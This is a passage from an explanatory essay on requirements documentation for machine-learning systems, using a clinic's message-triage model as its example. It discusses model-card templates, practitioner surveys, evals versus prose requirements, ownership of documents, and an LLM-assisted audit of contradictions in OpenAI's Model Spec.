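The method can turn a design choice into a requirement. From a model card that describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the researchers derived the requirement that the model "shall be" that size. The developers had chosen that size, but nobody necessarily needed it, and the requirement would prevent a later team from using a smaller model that worked just as well. The researchers also had to leave out Volere's field for the person who asked for each requirement, because the documents often didn't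 include that information. Without that person, a requirement is hard to question, since nobody can explain what would go wrong if it were dropped.

EARS captured between 37% and 79% of the relevant sentences, depending on the document, and Rupp's template between 41% and 80%. Limitations were hard to express in either template. One model card mentioned that its developers had tested the model only in English, which may be the most important information in the document for a clinic with Spanish-speaking patients. Rewriting that sentence as "The model shall be tested in several languages" would produce a sensible requirement but change what the card says.

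Volere captured every relevant sentence, largely because the researchers counted external factors as well as requirements. They wrote between 23% and 74% of the sentences as requirements and recorded the rest as external factors. Volere is still the more useful format for the clinic, which could record "tested only in English" as a risk and attach it to the requirement for Spanish. One researcher converted all the sentences and two others each checked samples. The conversion took judgment, so another team might well classify them differently.

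### Where practitioners expect documents to help

Busquim and Lima's seven participants voted on whether documentation of requirements, architecture and interfaces helps the two professions work together on each of seven tasks, from getting access to data to putting the model into production. All the participants agreed at least partly that it helps with the three tasks in which the model joins the rest of the product. One data scientist explained that if the team has written down a strict limit on response time and the model turns out to be slow, everyone can see that it is not ready.

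They disagreed about the earlier tasks, but the split was between the two discussion sessions rather than between data scientists and engineers. In one session, two data scientists and an engineer doubted that documentation helps with access to data or with evaluating the model. In the other, three data scientists and an engineer thought it helps with both, at least to some degree. On selecting data, their positions were reversed. Participants could change their votes after hearing one another, which may explain the agreement within each session. With only seven participants, the study can't show that either profession values documents more.

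The reasons for the doubts are clearer from the comments than from the votes. An engineer admitted having "no idea" how colleagues had evaluated the model in a current project. A data scientist had noticed that engineers soon stopped listening to presentations about metrics. Neither saw much need for engineers and data scientists to work together on evaluation. A third participant pointed out that people evaluate a model against the documented requirements, which makes the document matter even if engineers take no part in the evaluation.

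Participants supported clear responsibilities more strongly than they supported documents. All seven fully agreed that clear responsibilities were valuable for five of the seven tasks, and only one participant partly disagreed, on evaluation. The negotiation card's lack of an owner field therefore looks like a serious omission.

### Can evals replace the document?

A product requirements document describes in prose what a product has to do, for whom, and why. A team that follows the advice on Eugene Yan's website and starts from evals could conclude that it no longer needs the prose, because the evals already are its requirements.

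Examples and tests have clear advantages over prose requirements. The people who graded tweets for Shankar and colleagues interpreted the instruction about hashtags in two ways, and a single example showing an input with "#Nike" and the desired output would have settled which was meant. A test also fails when it no longer matches the product, while a written paragraph can be wrong for a year without anyone noticing.

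But a test can be precise and still leave out most of what the other professions need. In the example program in *MLTEing Models*, the requirement for accuracy comes down to one condition:

`accuracy.greater_than(0.85)`

This requirement makes it clear that a model scoring 0.84 fails. But a programmer who finds such a model at a tenth of the price can't tell whether a score below 0.85 would endanger someone's life or whether somebody just picked a round number. A nurse can't object to the requirement because she can't understand it.

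Tests also don't show how to handle cases that nobody included. If the clinic's evals contain no messages in Polish, a new programmer can't tell whether the team left them out on purpose or forgot them. If thirty test messages come from daughters and husbands, the programmer can't tell whether they also cover a neighbour who writes for the man next door. The team can settle this with a sentence of prose that gives the reason: "Treat messages from other people like the patient's own, because people who are very ill often can't write." Someone who knows the reason can decide cases that the team never thought of.

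When a language model grades the outputs, the grading instructions are also prose, so the same ambiguity arises. Asking a grader whether a reply is "caring" is no clearer than putting that word in a requirements document. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, argue that such graders are so easy to set up that they encourage evaluations without a stated audience or use. For example, research on summaries rarely specifies what kind of summary is being evaluated, or for which application. They propose 45 questions for the people who design the grader, and the answers would amount to a requirements document for the eval. The questions include what the criteria miss, whose values they contain, and whether anyone changed them while adjusting the grader.

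OpenAI publishes both its Model Spec, a long prose document about how its models should behave, and a set of test prompts for measuring whether they do. It has evidently found reasons to write the prose even though it can run as many tests as it likes.

For a small team, the practical answer is a short document and a set of tests that refer to each other. MLTE gives each scenario on the negotiation card an identifier, which links it to the tests that check it. If the clinic's requirement 7 covers messages from other people, the test results can list requirement 7 as passed or failed, and anyone can look up on the card why the test exists. The links also make it easy to spot a requirement without a test or a test that belongs to no requirement. Some requirements, such as "A doctor approves any change to the definition of urgent", will never have an automatic test, so a record that consisted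 only of evals would omit them.

### Stale, ownerless and contradictory documents

In *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems*, Piorkowski, González and colleagues (2020) summarise earlier findings on documentation for ordinary software. Programmers dislike writing it, so the job often falls to technical writers who do not know all the details. Users find the result incomplete, hard to read and out of date. Piorkowski and colleagues, most of them at IBM, had similar trouble when they helped IBM teams describe AI models. The teams found the descriptions hard to write, and it was hard to judge whether readers would consider them good.

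A record for a learned model can go out of date in more ways than one for ordinary software. The clinic's card can become wrong because the programmers retrain the model, because the clinic takes on children, or because its patients start to phone more. Only the first is a change to the software, and the programmers may never hear of the other two. The card's owner should therefore be someone who learns about changes at the clinic, perhaps the head nurse, and the card should list the changes that require a review. Zhao's proposed record of reliability, which includes a review date and a list of triggers, is a good example.

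Long documents are also harder to check for conflicts, because any two requirements may conflict and n requirements form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A card with 20 requirements has 190 pairs, which two people could check in an afternoon. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) audited the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec and divided it into 405 rules, which form over 80,000 pairs.

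Most rules have nothing to do with one another, so comparing every pair would have been expensive and mostly pointless. The researchers instead grouped the rules by topic and had a language model, Claude Opus 5, look for contradictions within each group. They compared only rules of equal rank, since higher-ranking rules already override lower-ranking ones under the Model Spec. To report a contradiction, the model had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied to it, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict.

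The model reported 13 contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one, a developer's program requests only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the assistant to translate without comment when a program will process the output, while another requires it to point out false premises. In another, a user asks the assistant to add comments to code that contains an error. One rule forbids changing anything the user did not ask to change, and another requires code that runs.

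Requiring a full explanation made a large difference. Without that requirement, the model reported 221 contradictions, of which the reviewers confirmed three. When it was given the whole document and simply asked to find contradictions, it reported 16, all of them false. In most of the false reports, the model had overlooked an exception or an example elsewhere in the text. A programmer who reads two lines of a requirements document in isolation could easily make the same mistake.

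Five contradictions among 405 rules is not many, though the number the audit missed is unknown. One of the five is doubtful under the researchers' own definition, which requires that no answer satisfy both rules. In that case, a mother describes conduct that endangers her child and asks the assistant to tell her she is not a bad mother. Under one rule the assistant "may" follow norms of politeness, and another forbids flattery. An assistant that declines to reassure her breaks neither rule, because permission to be polite is not an obligation. OpenAI's staff responded positively to all five reports and began to discuss them.

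The clinic could run into the same problem with far fewer rules. Its doctors want the software to flag any message in which a relative describes dangerous symptoms. Its lawyer wants the software to process a patient's health information only with that patient's consent. Both requirements are reasonable, but they conflict when a husband writes about his wife's fall and she hasn't consented. The clinic could rank its kinds of requirement in advance, as the Model Spec does. When two requirements have the same rank, someone has to decide between them, and the programmers won't know whom to ask if the card doesn't name an owner.

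### How much difference documents make

There is very little evidence that better documents lead to better products. Maffey and colleagues had not yet evaluated MLTE with practitioners when they proposed it, and the later survey by Lewis and colleagues collected opinions about a list of qualities. The work on model cards tested whether sentences fit templates. Piorkowski and colleagues came closest to studying documents themselves, but they studied the quality of the text, which can be clear and complete even if nobody wants the product it describes. They asked 35 people who build models to rate existing documentation for qualities such as completeness and clarity. They asked 19 others to write a section about a model they had recently built, some with examples to follow and some with questions about what the reader would need.

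Comparing teams that document well with teams that don't would not settle the question either. A team that keeps good records may also have more time, a more patient manager or a simpler product, and any of these could explain a better result. Giving teams the same task and randomly choosing which ones use a negotiation card would be more informative, provided the researchers judged the finished products and did not just ask the teams what they thought of the card.

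There are also limits to what a document could have changed in the cases researchers have described. A form with a field for success criteria would have shown the Brazilian team that it had recorded none, but someone would still have had to decide whom the categories were for. A manager in a hurry may also fill the field with something vague, which makes the gap harder to see.

The clinic can test whether its card works as a shared document by having a nurse and a programmer read it separately and write down what the software should do with the same 20 messages. If they give different answers for a message from a neighbour, the card has left that question open, and they can take it to whoever owns the card.
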